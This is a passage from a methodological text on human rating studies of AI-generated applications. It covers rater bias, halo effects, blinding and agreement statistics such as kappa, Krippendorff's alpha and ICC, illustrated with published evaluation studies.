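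Training raters before they start can reduce differences in how severely they score. Wei, Ebrahimi Pourasad and Maalej (2026), in *LikeThis! Empowering App Users to Submit UI Improvement Suggestions Instead of Complaints*, tested AI models that edit a screenshot of an app to fix a problem a user has reported. Three of the researchers wrote a guide that defined each rating criterion. Two of them rated 15 practice tasks separately and discussed their disagreements before rating the real sample. The procedure is sensible, but the paper reports agreement only for the real sample, so the effect of the practice round is unknown.

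Training can't fully replace experience, and inexperienced raters can seem lenient because they miss errors. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to write five requirements each for a programming environment and then judge an AI model's rewrites. The ten more experienced participants reported factual or logical errors in six of their 50 rewrites, while the other 16 reported them in one of their 80. Each person judged different rewrites, so the experienced group may have received more rewrites with errors. But if inexperienced raters do miss subtle errors, their leniency won't cancel out when one tool's faults are obvious and the other's are hidden, because they will take points off only the first tool.

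### Raters who use only part of the scale

Some raters rarely give a 1 or a 5, while others give mostly 1s and 5s. A crossed design only partly cancels this difference, because raters who use the ends of the scale still have more influence on the average. Suppose two raters give Tool A a 4 and Tool B a 3, and a third gives Tool A a 1 and Tool B a 5. Tool B has the higher average, 3.67 to 3, although two of the three raters preferred Tool A.

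The limits of the scale also keep severity from canceling completely. On a five-point scale, a rater who is one point too lenient gives a 5 both to an application with a quality of 4 and to one with a quality of 5, because the scale has no 6. The difference between the two applications disappears from that rater's scores.

Automated judges also differ in severity and in how widely they spread their scores. Liu and colleagues had two AI models score the same applications, generated by 17 models, on scales from 0 to 100. The average usability score was 60.1 from one judge and 75.7 from the other. On looks, the best and worst of the 17 models were 26.8 points apart for the first judge and 44.2 for the second. Before combining the scores, the researchers rescaled each judge's scores for each quality to the same average and spread, so that no quality counted for more just because its scores varied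 more. The two judges' overall rankings were still nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

Researchers can rescale human scores in the same way, but not reliably when a rater has scored only a few applications. If a rater gives three applications a 3, a 3 and a 4, researchers can't tell whether the rater avoids the ends of the scale or the applications were all mediocre. Describing each level of the scale in words is a better first step, ideally with a training example that deserves a 1 and another that deserves a 5.

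### The halo effect from looks to function

The halo effect can make completeness scores favor the tool with the prettier pages. A crossed design doesn't remove this bias, because the bias favors one tool over the other. A larger panel doesn't remove it either if most people react to good looks in the same way. In the example study, Tool A leads Tool B by 0.5 on user experience and 0.4 on functional completeness. If a fifth of the user experience lead carried over to the completeness scores, the halo effect would account for 0.1 of the 0.4 lead.

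Early evidence for this effect came from a 1995 study of cash machine screens in Japan. Kurosu and Kashimura showed people 26 layouts and asked how beautiful and how easy to use each one seemed. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.59. Tractinsky, who recounts the study in *Replicating and Extending Research on Relations between Visual Aesthetics and Usability* (2013), doubted that the result would hold elsewhere. He also suspected the method, because people had rated both qualities while looking at the same slide.

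Tractinsky therefore ran three studies in Israel. The first, with 104 people, copied the original procedure. The second, with 81, asked about beauty and ease of use in separate rounds, and the third, with 108, presented the layouts and questions in random order on individual computers. If anything, the correlations were higher than in Japan, so asking the two questions together was not the main cause. But participants only looked at the layouts, so they had little besides appearance to judge from.

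Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, tested whether people still find attractive layouts more usable after using them. In the experiment, 132 students rated nine ATM layouts, then performed 11 tasks, such as withdrawing cash, on a simulated machine. Each student used a layout they had rated as attractive, average or ugly. For about half of them, the machine also had delays averaging nine seconds per task and buttons that did not respond to the first press. Afterward, students with better-looking layouts rated the machine as more usable, but the delays and faulty buttons did not affect usability ratings.

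There are reasons to doubt that people ignore broken buttons to this extent. Each student rated only one machine after use, so students with the slow version couldn't compare it with the fast one. The layouts also arranged the same buttons and displays differently, and a tidy arrangement may be both prettier and easier to use.

Later experiments found that looks did not affect how usable people found a product. In *Is beautiful really usable?* (2012), Tuch, Roth and colleagues gave each of 80 people one of four versions of an online shop, either attractive or unattractive and either easy or hard to use. The shop's usability affected how attractive people found it after using it, but not the reverse, so a halo can also spread from function to looks. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* also found that changes in usability affected scores on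 the System Usability Scale, while changes in looks did not. *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty* (2010) reviewed 25 correlations between beauty and perceived usability from 15 earlier papers and found that they varied widely, possibly because researchers often did not choose their products systematically.

A halo effect is most likely when raters have barely used the software. *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* cites an earlier study in which people gave very stable usability ratings after seeing a screenshot for 50 milliseconds. Nobody can test a function in that time, so stable ratings don't prove that raters have judged how the software works.

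Ratings of looks and usability can be highly correlated without a halo effect. In *UICrit* (2024), a collection of designers' ratings of app screens, the correlation was 0.875. The paper suggests that poor looks can make a screen harder to use, and that designers who work hard on one quality probably work hard on the other. Liu and colleagues' automated scores also suggest a real link. Their AI judge scored looks from screenshots and usability from a record of interactions, which leaves less room for a halo effect. Even so, the 17 models' average scores for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.85. For individual applications, it was only 0.36. Some AI models apparently produce applications that are both better-looking and easier to use, although a single good-looking application can still work badly.

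One of Liu and colleagues' comparisons seems to show a halo effect. A person chose between two Sudoku games that different models had built from the same request. One had a polished page but crashed when the player entered the game, and the other looked plain but worked. The person preferred the polished one, while the automated benchmark scored the working one higher. Among the 50 pairs with the largest differences in benchmark score, this was the only one where the human vote disagreed with the benchmark.

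Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the vote how the rater weighed looks against function. The rater may have noticed the crash and still liked the first game better, perhaps as a design that someone could repair, or may never have started the game. This would be a halo effect in the strict sense only if the rater mistook the polished game for a working one. Asking whether the game worked would have helped to separate these explanations.

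To limit the halo effect, researchers can have raters carry out a fixed list of tasks and record which ones worked before they score appearance. Researchers can also have different people judge function and appearance. Separating the two questions is probably not enough alone, since it did not lower the correlation in Tractinsky's studies.

### Order and fatigue

A score also depends on what the rater has just seen. A page with one dead button may get a 4 after an application that crashed and a 3 after a flawless one. Practice can also affect scores. In *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, usability scores rose when people used the system repeatedly, possibly because they noticed they were getting better at it. If Tool B's application always comes second, Tool B benefits from that practice.

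Even in a crossed design, where every rater scores both tools, the order in which raters see the tools can bias the comparison. Suppose raters are more tired by the second application and score it 0.3 points lower. If Tool B always comes second, it appears 0.3 points worse than an equally good Tool A. If each rater instead starts with Tool A for five of the ten prompts and with Tool B for the other five, both tools lose the same amount on average, and the difference between them is unaffected.

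Randomizing the order has the same effect on average but is less dependable in a small study. If a coin toss decides the order for each of ten prompts, there is about a one-in-three chance that one tool will come first at least seven times. With only three raters, it is better to balance the order deliberately and randomize only which prompts start with Tool A.

Balancing the order in which raters see the applications doesn't help if the effect of one application on the next is stronger in one direction. A crash may make the next application look much better, while a good application may make the next one look only slightly worse. Wei and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by using different screenshots in each of their three experiments, so no rater saw the same screen in more than one experiment.

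Raters also score less carefully when they are tired. In *CFCEval* (Cheng and Yang, 2025), two judges each scored all 362 security repairs that four AI tools had written, using a scale from 1 to 5. The paper lists fatigue, subjectivity and differences in expertise as threats, and its remedies include a shared rubric, blinding and randomization. Random order spreads the tired judges' scores across all the tools, but those scores are still noisier. Shorter sessions would reduce the fatigue.

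### Careless answers

A rater who gives everything a 3 makes the difference between two tools look smaller without favoring either. If two careful raters put Tool A ahead by 0.6 on average, adding this third rater reduces the lead to 0.4. Random answers also shrink the lead on average, and they add noise. In a crossed design, carelessness is therefore more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one, unless raters get careless toward the end and the same tool always comes last.

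Researchers can catch some careless raters with an item such as "Please select 'Disagree'", or by checking how long a rater used each application. Such screening matters most for anonymous raters recruited online. But researchers may also discard honest scores they don't like. To remove what they call irresponsible votes, Liu and colleagues had six more people review and correct every vote, and two others then checked a random fifth of them. This probably removed some accidental clicks. But a reviewer who overrules an unusual preference replaces the rater's opinion with their own, and the paper does not report how many votes changed. It is safer to define carelessness in advance and apply the definition without seeing which tool a score favors.

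### Knowing which tool made the application

People who know which tool they are rating bring expectations about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people recruited online each used one language model. The researchers varied the description of a model separately from the model itself, which makes the study useful here even though it did not involve generated applications.

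Each person used one of six models, a weak, a middle and a strong one from each of the GPT and Claude families. Before the tasks, a web page introduced the model with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for 54 people, described a stronger model from the same family for another 54, and described a weaker one for the remaining 54. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5. Every model was paired with every description in its family, and nine people tried each of the 18 combinations.

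Everyone then did the same three tasks with the model: creating an image that matched a target, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases from sets of initials. Participants had to spend at least five minutes on each task, and the best result in each earned a $10 bonus. The researchers replaced ten people who had ignored the tasks or barely tried, choosing them without knowing which description each had seen.

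Participants filled in two questionnaires before and after the tasks, one on the model's usefulness and ease of use and one mainly on its perceived intelligence. The average ratings before use were as follows:

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than it was | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Worse than it was | 3.96 | 4.79 |

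The differences between the top and bottom rows are statistically significant on both questionnaires. For perceived intelligence, most of the difference came from people who had read that their model was weaker than it was.

The paper treats these ratings as an effect of the web page, but one sentence in its description of the procedure places the first questionnaires before the page. If that sentence is right, the page cannot have caused the differences in the table. The sentence is probably a mistake, because the paper states elsewhere that people saw the page first.

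After people used the models, their ratings moved toward the models' real abilities. Ratings fell among people who had expected too much and rose among those who had expected too little, and they changed more when the description was less accurate. The gap between the two groups narrowed but did not close. The paper shows each group's changes only in a chart and lists no statistical test of the remaining gap. But the people who had read an overly favorable description were using weaker models on average, because the page could not make the strongest model sound any better, so better models can't explain why this group's ratings stayed higher.

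The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the results. GPT-5 scored each participant's submissions from 1 to 5, using a list of criteria for each task. Stronger models led to better results regardless of the description on the page.

The researchers then looked for what predicted the change in each person's ratings. In the table below, a value of 0.47 means that people who were one standard deviation higher on the predictor had a change in rating that averaged 0.47 standard deviations higher.

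| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the results | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence when working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

All six values except the two for quality are clearly statistically significant. Morabito and colleagues conclude that ratings reflect expectations at least as much as the model.

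That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The quality scores were rough. On a sample that people also scored, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only about 0.30 with the human average, so they could predict ratings poorly even if quality mattered. The other two predictors came from the same people who gave the ratings, so a good mood could have raised both the predictors and the ratings. The analysis also concerns the change in each person's ratings, and a model could deserve and get a high rating both before and after use. The experiment is still good evidence that a description can shift ratings without changing the quality of the work.

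The descriptions affected people's behavior most clearly in the last task, where those who had expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages. This may be because inventing funny phrases is the most open-ended of the three tasks, or because the effect grows over a session. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which, because everyone did the tasks in the same order.

GPT-5's scores also show the difference between severity and a leaning. GPT-5 scored results from GPT models 0.33 points higher than the human raters did, and results from Claude models 0.15 points higher. The 0.15 points common to both families are leniency, which cancels when we compare the families. The remaining 0.18 points would be a leaning toward GPT-5's own family, although a difference of that size could also be chance.

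Knowing which tool generated an application probably affects raters in the same way as the web page in this experiment. The effect may differ considerably in size, because the raters use a finished product and often compare several. But before use, scores on the five-point questionnaire differed by 0.25 points between the best and worst descriptions, more than half of the 0.4 points that separate the tools in the example study. A crossed design doesn't cancel this effect, because each rater expects different things from different tools.

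The usual remedy is blinding, or hiding which tool made each application. This takes more than removing names. Wei and colleagues also shuffled the order of the edited screenshots and added white borders so that an image's shape would not reveal the model. For a generated website, researchers would have to remove footers, web addresses and default icons that identify the tool. Even then, a rater who has used the tool may recognize its style. To check for this, researchers can ask raters after scoring to guess which tool made each application. If the raters guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

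Raters cannot be blinded when they have to know what they are using. Mircea and colleagues had to tell their participants, for informed consent, that an AI model had rewritten the requirements. They note that knowing this could have raised the ratings, if participants trusted AI or wanted to please the researchers, or lowered them, if participants were skeptical. Researchers can ask participants what they expect before they start, as Morabito and colleagues recommend, and account for the answers in the analysis.

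### Authors who rate their own system

Developers who rate their own system know what it is supposed to do and have a stake in the result. A crossed design, in which every rater scores every system, does not remove either source of bias. Even an honest developer may start with the right button, avoid a function that often fails, or excuse a fault that has a good technical reason.

Wei and colleagues' study shows how far blinding can help. The two raters were also authors of the paper, and one experiment tested a step in their own method, in which a language model writes out a detailed solution before an image model edits the screenshot. They rated how well screenshots edited with and without this step fixed the problem, from 1 (not fixed) to 3 (fully fixed). When the image model also received a marking of the area to change, the average was 2.75 with the step and 1.64 without it. When it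 had no marking, the average was 2.74 with the step and 2.48 without it.

The paper is probably too confident in describing it as practically impossible for the raters to guess which version they were looking at. The researchers' own early trials had shown that editing without the extra step often gave incomplete or irrelevant results, so an incomplete edit was a clue. Bias is unlikely to explain the first difference, which is more than half the length of the scale, especially since anyone can see whether small text has become larger. But the second difference is only 0.26, and two hopeful raters could have produced a good part of it.

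Outside raters would have removed most of this doubt. If a team can't find enough of them, it can ask one or two outsiders to score a random part of the sample. If the authors' scores favor their own system by more than the outsiders' scores do on the same applications, the difference is an estimate of the authors' bias.

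## Measuring how far raters agree

The simplest measure of how closely raters' scores match is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but some of that agreement happens by chance.

Suppose two raters each check the same 100 features and mark 90 as working. If both had picked their 90 at random, they would both mark about 81 features as working and about one as broken, so they would agree on about 82 percent. Actual agreement of 90 percent would be only 8 percentage points more than expected by chance.

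### Cohen's kappa and weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To find $p_e$, researchers take the share of items each rater gave a label, multiply the two raters' shares, and add the results across labels. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed only as often as expected by chance.

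The same percentage agreement can produce very different kappas. In each row below, two raters agree on 90 of 100 features, and each marks five of the other ten as working:

| Both "working" | Both "broken" | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the raters never agree that a feature is broken, so the row gives no evidence that they can recognize one. But the sample may contain too few broken features for a fair test. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics, recommends considering how common each label is.

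Chance also explains much of the agreement in *DesignPref* (2025), in which trained designers chose the better design from each pair of screens. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4 percent of the pairs. Since people choosing at random would agree on half, kappa is (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.248, which is the average the paper reports.

For scores from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa has another weakness: it treats a 4 and a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

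$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

In this formula, $o_{ij}$ is the share of items to which the first rater gave $i$ and the second gave $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty, usually the distance between the two scores or its square. With squared distances, the penalty is 1 for a one-point disagreement and 16 for a four-point disagreement.

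The difference is large for Raters 1 and 2 in the earlier table on severity. Rater 1 gave the three applications 5, 4 and 3, and Rater 2 gave them 4, 3 and 2. They never gave an application the same score, so their ordinary kappa is −0.29, which is worse than chance. With squared penalties, their kappa rises to 0.57 because their scores were always one point apart.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if some scores are missing. It compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement expected by chance:

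$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two scores for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two scores drawn at random from the whole data set. For the three raters above, the three pairs of scores for each application differ by 1, 1 and 2 points, so the average squared difference is 2. Two scores drawn from all nine have an average squared difference of 3. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The calculation does not depend on which rater gave each score, so it counts a rater's severity as disagreement.

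Alpha depends on how researchers measure the distance between two scores. The designers in *DesignPref* also marked how strongly they preferred a design, which gave four possible answers. Alpha was 0.104 when any two different answers counted as equally far apart. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports the same figures for what appear to be the same ratings, and adds that alpha was 0.265 when the calculation took the order of the answers into account.

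### Two intraclass correlations for the same scores

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the things rated. Unlike alpha, it can separate a rater's severity from noise if every rater scores every application. There are two main versions for this design:

$$\text{ICC(C,1)} = \frac{v_{\text{app}}}{v_{\text{app}} + v_{\text{noise}}} \qquad \text{ICC(A,1)} = \frac{v_{\text{app}}}{v_{\text{app}} + v_{\text{rater}} + v_{\text{noise}}}$$

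Each $v$ is a variance. $v_{\text{app}}$ measures how much applications differ in quality, $v_{\text{rater}}$ measures how much raters differ in severity, and $v_{\text{noise}}$ measures all remaining variation. C stands for consistency, A for absolute agreement, and 1 for the score of a single rater.

For the three raters, the applications' averages are 4, 3 and 2, which have a variance of 1. The raters' own averages are also 4, 3 and 2, so their variance is 1 as well. There is no noise, because each rater's scores differ from the others' by exactly the same amount on every application. (In noisy data, researchers first subtract the part of each variance that noise would produce.) The two ICCs are:

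$$\text{ICC(C,1)} = \frac{1}{1+0} = 1.0 \qquad \text{ICC(A,1)} = \frac{1}{1+1+0} = 0.5$$

Consistency is perfect because all three raters rank and space the applications identically, but absolute agreement is much lower because they give the same application different scores.

A paper that compares tools mainly needs consistency if every rater scores every tool, because differences in severity then cancel out. A paper needs absolute agreement if different raters score different tools, or if it reports a score such as 4.2 out of 5 as a result in itself. The first application in the example averages 4, but it would have scored 5 with only Rater 1 and 3 with only Rater 3.

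If different raters score different applications, researchers usually can't separate severity from noise and use a one-way ICC. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had 21 graduate students evaluate the reasoning that AI models wrote out before producing code. Three students assessed each task, and the researchers calculated

$$\text{ICC}(1,k) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B}$$

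where $MS_B$ measures the variation between tasks, $MS_W$ the variation among scores for the same task, and $k$ is the number of raters per task. The results were 0.926 for efficiency, 0.934 for logical consistency and 0.863 for completeness. These values describe the average of three raters, which is more reliable than one rater's score. For completeness, the corresponding value for a single rater would be about 0.68.

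An ICC also depends on how much the applications differ in quality. If the variance is 1 for quality and 0.25 for noise, the ICC is 1/1.25, or 0.8. If the same raters score applications that are more alike, with a quality variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.5, even though the raters are just as careful.

Raters can disagree about which tool is better even when the ICC is high. All three may find the calculators good and the games bad, whichever tool made them, and that agreement can raise the ICC. In the invented study of Tool A and Tool B, Tool A led by 0.4 on functional completeness. That lead is more convincing if the three raters put Tool A ahead by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 than if their differences are 1.5, 0.2 and −0.5, because in the second case one rater prefers Tool B. Researchers who compare tools should report each rater's difference along with the ICC.

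### The human check in ICAE-Bench

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, tested AI agents that build whole software projects from vague requests. An AI critic compared each project's code with that of an existing project on which the request was based. To check the critic, three graduate annotators independently scored 200 of the generated projects from 0 to 100 on three criteria:

| Criterion | ICC for consistency | ICC for absolute agreement |
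|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity (similar behavior and concepts) | 0.240 | 0.241 |
| API similarity (similar functions for other programs to call) | 0.320 | 0.269 |
| Design quality (well-organized code) | 0.367 | 0.221 |

Peng and colleagues call the agreement "positive but moderate." All six values are below 0.50, which counts as poor on the scale that Xue and colleagues use.

For design quality, the gap between 0.367 and 0.221 is consistent with some annotators scoring more harshly than others. Taken at face value, the two values imply that about 22 percent of the variation in scores came from the projects, 40 percent from the annotators' severity and 38 percent from everything else. Three annotators are too few to estimate severity precisely, but a single annotator's design score means little unless we know who gave it. For semantic similarity, there is almost no gap, so severity can't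 explain the low agreement. The annotators apparently disagreed about which projects were closer to the originals.

The critic's scores correlated with the average human scores at between 0.372 and 0.471. Because the annotators disagreed with each other this much, we can't tell how much of the mismatch was due to the critic.

### Contested items in three software benchmarks

A single agreement statistic can also hide which items the raters disagree about. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed human ratings from three software engineering benchmarks. The raters scored short code summaries and the readability of code from 1 to 5, and commit messages (notes in which developers describe a change to a program) from 0 to 4.

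The researchers calculated alpha for all items and again for the contested ones. A summary counted as contested if its three raters all gave different scores, and a commit message if its highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. A piece of code counted as contested if fewer than three of its nine raters gave the median score.

| What the raters scored | Items | Raters per item | Alpha, all items | Contested share | Alpha, contested items |
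|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: adequate content | 1,163 | 3 | 0.75 | 4% (Java), 12% (Python) | 0.01 |
| Summaries: conciseness | 1,163 | 3 | 0.52 | 3% (Java), 6% (Python) | −0.23 |
| Summaries: fluency | 1,163 | 3 | 0.50 | 5% (Java), 10% (Python) | −0.21 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 400 | 6 | 0.57 | 45% | 0.24 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 400 | 6 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | 0.23 | 7% | −0.02 |

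The low values in the last column are expected, because the researchers picked those items for their disagreement. The contested shares are more informative. At least two raters were two or more points apart on half of the messages when rating how well they explained why a change was made, even though the alpha for that item was a respectable 0.69. The shares are not comparable between benchmarks, because the definitions differ and six people are more likely than three to include someone with an unusual opinion.

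Readability had the lowest overall agreement, although the nine raters were all computer science students. Clear instructions may explain part of the higher agreement on summaries. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) collected the summary ratings for *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. In an older collection, they had found an alpha of only about 0.2 for content. They gave their own raters guidelines on how to interpret the scores and got 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. But the raters and summaries also changed, so the guidelines may not account for the whole difference.

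### How an automated judge can seem better than a human

Researchers had used the same three benchmarks to test whether AI models can replace human raters. Such tests often measure how closely a model's scores match the median human score, then compare that with how closely the humans match one another. This favors the model, because the median smooths out individual errors, while a comparison between two humans includes the errors of both. If three raters give a piece of code 2, 3 and 4, a model that gives it a 3 matches the median exactly, although every pair of humans differs by one or two points.

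On readability, the model Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median of the nine students, who had an alpha of 0.23 among themselves. He and colleagues then gave the students the same advantage by comparing each one with the median of the other eight. The resulting alpha was 0.40, higher than the model's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Looking only at contested items can also make a model seem better than it is. If researchers select items because two raters disagree about them, those raters will necessarily agree poorly on these items, while a third scorer, whose scores did not affect the selection, can easily fall between them. GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than the humans at judging the content of contested summaries. He and colleagues therefore selected summaries on which two human raters disagreed and treated the third rater as the judge in place of the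 model. This human judge's lead in alpha was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries.

They also tested three more recent models, all of which now have successors. The table shows alpha with the human median over all items. The human column compares each rater's score with the median of the other raters' scores.

| What the judge scored | Single human | Original AI judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
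|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: adequate content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability of code | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The study made nine such comparisons, counting the two programming languages separately. In all nine, each of the three newer models scored significantly below the single human. They also did not consistently outperform the older judges. But the researchers reused the original studies' prompts, and prompts written for the newer models might have worked better.

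CodeVisionary, a system in which several AI agents negotiate a score, did better on readability, with an alpha of 0.52. In one additional check, its scores were significantly closer to the panel's than a single student's were. It therefore predicts the students' consensus well, but this doesn't show that the consensus was right.

### Agreement on a shared mistake

Agreement statistics cannot reveal a mistake that all the raters share, such as judging completeness by counting menu entries. Researchers need evidence from outside the panel to detect such a mistake.

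In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *WebCraftBench*, obtained such evidence from an independent expert. The study concerned teachers' messages to an AI platform, not software, but the raters' task was similar. Three trained people and five AI models labeled 2,560 messages using a list of 72 topics, such as grading or lesson planning. Because a message could have several labels, the researchers measured agreement as the number of labels two raters shared divided by the number that either of them used. This overlap averaged 0.52 between two humans and 0.30 between a human and a model.

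By the usual logic, the models had done worse. An education expert then compared 855 pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In 515 pairs, the expert had a preference between a human's labels and a model's, and chose the human's 51.5 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from half.

The expert sided against the humans on some labels they had agreed on fairly well. The overlap between humans for "Entire Lesson Planning" was 0.50. When only one of the two sets in a pair included this label, the expert endorsed it 56 percent of the time if a model had applied it and 32 percent if a human had. The researchers conclude that the humans shared too narrow an idea of when to use the label. The three had trained together over several rounds, which may have taught them the same narrow reading. The models also made shared mistakes, such as applying "Tiered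 Scaffolding" (support adapted to students' levels) too freely. The expert endorsed that label 27 percent of the time when a model had applied it, compared with 86 percent for humans.

The study used only one expert, and another might have sided with the human raters. The results for individual topics also rest on few cases, typically about 18 disputed pairs. The study therefore does not prove that the humans were wrong about lesson planning, but it shows that an outside expert may reject answers that a panel agrees on.

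An expert could similarly check a sample of the scores for generated applications, including scores on which all raters agreed, without knowing which tool built each application. Researchers can also check functional completeness by testing the functions directly.

### Disagreement about taste

Agreement can be low even among careful raters, because their preferences may differ. One person may like a dense page that shows everything at once, while another prefers a sparse one. Each can give the same scores again a week later, and the average of their scores would describe neither person's experience.

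The designers in *DesignPref* were trained, and each compared 600 pairs of screens, yet they often disagreed. Agreement was lowest, at about 54 to 57 percent, for login screens, camera and media player screens, and terms and conditions pages. It was higher for screen types where designers more often had a strong preference. This suggests that they could agree when one design was clearly better, and that they chose by taste or chance when the two were close.

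In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, some of the disagreement about the strength of a preference arose because participants "set different bars" for calling a preference strong. One designer chose one of the two milder answers for 6 percent of the pairs, and another did so for 99.5 percent.

Researchers can separate differences in taste from noise by asking raters to score some of the same applications again. A rater who repeats the earlier scores has a stable opinion, even if nobody else shares it. If the scores change at random, the disagreement is mostly noise. When raters' differences are stable, reporting how many preferred each design is more useful than training them until they agree.

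Taste is less likely to explain disagreement about functional completeness. Raters may reasonably differ on whether a booking page needs a photo gallery, but not on whether its form saves a booking. If they disagree about the form, it's more likely that some raters didn't try it or that the instructions were unclear.

### What research guidelines ask authors to report

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) requires researchers to define what the raters are judging and to share any questionnaire they have designed. Researchers should also report how far the raters agree and show the distribution of ratings for each item, not only the average. If the judgment depends on values or culture, they should describe the raters' backgrounds.

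The guidelines use Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha. Researchers should discard data with an alpha below 0.667, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and treat data as reliable from 0.8 upward. The *UI2App* annotators reached an alpha of 0.72 on whether an interaction worked, which would support tentative conclusions, though its 95 percent interval extends slightly below 0.667. Other scales are more lenient. Crupi and colleagues call anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement, a range that includes values between 0.61 and 0.667, where Krippendorff would discard the data.

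Baltes and colleagues suggest that two or three experts aim for an alpha above 0.8 by first rating a batch together and writing down their decision rules. They then rate further batches separately, calculate agreement, discuss their differences and revise the rules. Once agreement has stayed high for two or three batches, one person may rate the rest alone. This works well for checking whether listed features are present. It is less suitable for user experience, because the discussions could reduce the differences in taste that the study is supposed to record. In their guidelines, Baltes and colleagues also warn that reliable ratings are not necessarily valid, and they expect researchers to explain why their raters' judgments should be valid.

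*Counting on Consensus* adds that authors should report confidence intervals, describe which raters scored which items, and account for missing scores. Confidence intervals are especially useful for small panels, where a few changed scores can move alpha considerably. He et al. also ask researchers to publish every rater's individual scores. For a panel of three, these fit in a small table, and readers can use them to calculate whichever statistic suits their question.

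## What averaging over several raters achieves

If one rater scores an application half a point too high and another scores it half a point too low, their average is right. Averaging cancels errors only if they are unrelated to one another. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, gives the reliability of an average when errors are unrelated.

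### From one rater to a panel

Suppose the scores for a set of applications have a variance of 1, with a share $r$ coming from real differences between the applications and the rest, $1-r$, from the raters' errors. The reliability of a single rater's score, an ICC, is then $r$.

Now let $k$ raters score each application and average their scores. The real differences between applications stay the same. The sum of $k$ independent errors has a variance of $k(1-r)$, and dividing a sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$, so the error variance of the average is $(1-r)/k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

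$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, two raters reach 0.57, three reach 0.67, six reach 0.80 and ten reach 0.87. The first few additional raters help the most.

Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula in *k-Rater Reliability* by collecting the same ratings twice. In each round, online workers rated 353 pairs of words for similarity in meaning, with 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two rounds had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.574, while averages of 13 ratings had an alpha of 0.940. The formula predicts 0.946 from the single-rating alpha. Even when Wong and Paritosh estimated $r$ from only two ratings per pair, the predictions stayed close to the measured values for up to 13 raters.

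### Three designers for each web page

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected similar data on web pages for *AUV-BENCH*. They recruited 51 professional designers with at least three years of experience; nearly half had five years or more. Before rating, the designers studied 40 example pages, one for each score from 1 to 5 on each of eight criteria. Three designers then independently rated each of 1,395 pages, which produced 33,480 scores.

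Deng and colleagues removed all the scores from seven of the 51 designers because each had given the same extreme score, either 1 or 5, to everything they rated. That is a lot of careless raters among experienced professionals who had just gone through calibration. The rule was also narrow, since a designer who gave every page a 3 would have stayed in.

The table shows how far the remaining designers agreed. The last column applies the Spearman-Brown formula to the published ICCs.

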